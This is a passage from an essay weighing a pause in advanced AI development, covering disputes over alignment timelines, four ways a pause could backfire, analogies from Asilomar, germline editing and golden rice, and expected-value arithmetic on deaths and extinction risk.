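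Much of the disagreement is about how long safety research will take. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping the researchers. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. If Amodei is right about the time needed, pacing might be enough.

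Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

If the United States paused, it could use up part of its lead and get nothing in return. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single company could limit that kind of loss by stopping its frontier training runs, moving the staff to alignment and product work, and resuming if the pause didn't lead others to stop. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and Irving acknowledges that companies don't usually act on such evidence.

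People can also be too quick to call coordination impossible. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* pokes fun at people who think they might build a machine that turns the world into a paradise but consider it delusional to try to coordinate many people. Persuading rival governments may still be harder than building the machine, but persuasion deserves a serious attempt before anyone rules it out.

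### Four ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, if people warn of disaster and none comes, others may ignore them later, when the danger is greater. Four of the 14 could make the pause itself worse than no pause.

#### The work moves elsewhere

If only careful developers stop, investors and researchers have a reason to move to careless ones, who may then take the lead. Similarly, an exemption for national security could push AI work within a country from companies into the military, where there is more secrecy and more interest in destructive uses. A pause can prevent these shifts only if it covers nearly everyone who could build advanced AI.

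#### Hardware accumulates

Suppose governments stop large training runs for five years, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms alone would make a training run at the end of the pause about as effective as one 243 times larger today. Developers could then make several years' progress in a few months, and people would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

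Governments could avoid some of this by restricting chips and research too, or by lifting the pause gradually. Carlsmith prefers a system in which developers need approval for each new stage, instead of a single pause after which the race resumes.

#### Enforcement becomes oppressive

As algorithms improve, a dangerous project needs fewer chips. Inspectors would have to watch owners with fewer and fewer chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary home computers. A government could use the same powers against journalists or political opponents.

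Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. That is a serious point, but a pause might only postpone this danger while adding surveillance. Carlsmith worries that international restraint could also concentrate power, particularly if one body both halted AI projects and approved new ones.

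#### The pause becomes permanent

Bostrom explains how people could keep postponing something they really want. A swimmer at the edge of a cold lake intends to jump in but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Governments might likewise plan to launch superintelligence but lose their nerve each time the date arrives.

This could happen even if nobody procrastinated. The people in charge are usually neither very old nor very sick, so they might prefer to wait a few decades for a safer launch. By then, other healthy people would be in charge, with the same reason to wait. Competition normally prevents this because someone eventually goes ahead, but a strictly enforced treaty would remove it.

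#### Loose or tight?

A single pause is unlikely to have all these problems in their worst form. Work can move elsewhere if enforcement is loose, while strict enforcement increases the risk of oppression or a permanent pause. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer alone, while it is ahead, relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any current lead is only a few months, which would be far too short if Lifland is right about how long alignment takes.

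### Would anyone start again?

A temporary pause could last much longer than intended if investors pull out. wolajacy thinks lost investment would be hard to restart, and so expects a pause to cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding. AI progress would then depend only on Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips.

A pause could well frighten investors, who have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. But AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. If chips kept getting cheaper during a pause, the next boom would also need less money to start. And if investment did collapse, developers would buy fewer chips, so they would have less hardware available when the pause ended.

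In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that if AI development stopped, it would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone who is on fire but won't let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about advanced AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

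#### Asilomar

The history of genetic engineering offers some support for this. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked scientists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to the risk. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

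Scientists paused a promising technology for about seven months, and it flourished afterwards. But they were a small group who largely policed themselves, without hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. The case shows that a field can restart after a pause, but it is weak evidence about whether rival AI companies would stop in the first place.

#### Germline editing

Restraint has lasted much longer for human germline editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants can inherit. Dozens of countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

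The prohibitions didn't stop him, but most other researchers have held back. They haven't forgotten the technology, though, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop it. The restraint has lasted partly because couples who might pass on a genetic disease can usually screen their embryos instead. Advanced AI might cure diseases that nothing else can, so there would be more pressure to lift a ban on it.

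#### Golden rice

Golden rice is a harder case for Grace. Scientists engineered it to provide vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. They published their first results in 2000, but the Philippines didn't approve it for commercial growing until 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. The rice was potentially valuable, but the children who needed it had little political power. Superintelligence would have more powerful supporters, including investors, generals and elderly voters.

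#### How long is too long?

Grace is probably right that a halt wouldn't last forever. But a 50-year halt, though a small delay on the impersonal view, would outlast most people alive now.

Grace also claims that the stakes of over-regulating AI are "minuscule" compared with the stakes of under-regulating it. This is plausible if future people count or the risk is high, but much less plausible to someone who counts only people alive now and puts the risk at a fraction of 1%.

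### What each side must show

If we judge a pause by its results, it is wrong only if we expect it to lead to more deaths than it prevents. Each year 62 million people die, about 0.8% of those now alive, and a year's delay could lead to roughly that many deaths at most. A one-year pause would be expected to save more people than it harmed if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would have saved only a quarter of those who die, a cut of more than 0.2 points would be enough.

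We also have to allow for the chance that the pause makes things worse. Suppose the launch risk is 20%. A five-year pause would cut it to 10% if it worked, but raise it to 30% if it backfired, for example by putting a careless developer in the lead. With b as the chance that it backfires, the number of existing people it protects, in expectation, is

8 billion × (10% − 20% × b) = 800 million − 1,600 million × b

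About 310 million people die in five years. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the pause is worthwhile only if b is below about 31%. If AI would have prevented half of them, b can be as high as 40%. If b is 50%, the pause protects nobody on balance, no matter how few people die waiting.

These calculations leave out future people, whose inclusion would strengthen the case for a pause, and the chance that the pause becomes permanent, which would weaken it. If a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years of life, as Bostrom assumes, never launching would take nearly as many years from them as dying in a failed launch. A 5% chance that the pause never ends would then cancel out most of the benefit of cutting launch risk by five percentage points. If AI didn't cure ageing, a permanent pause would matter much less to people alive today.

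Supporters of a pause therefore have to show that AI is dangerous and explain how people would use the time to make it safer, how they would stop the work from moving elsewhere, and what would end the pause. Besides showing that people will die waiting, opponents need good evidence that the risk is already very low, that a pause wouldn't reduce it much, or that the attempt would probably backfire.

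A pause could also be wrong because it breaks a duty to build advanced AI. But the rescue argument supports such a duty only when the danger is small enough, so it can't show that pausing is wrong while people still dispute whether the danger is that small. If researchers learned to build advanced AI at very little risk, the same argument would count heavily against continuing the pause.
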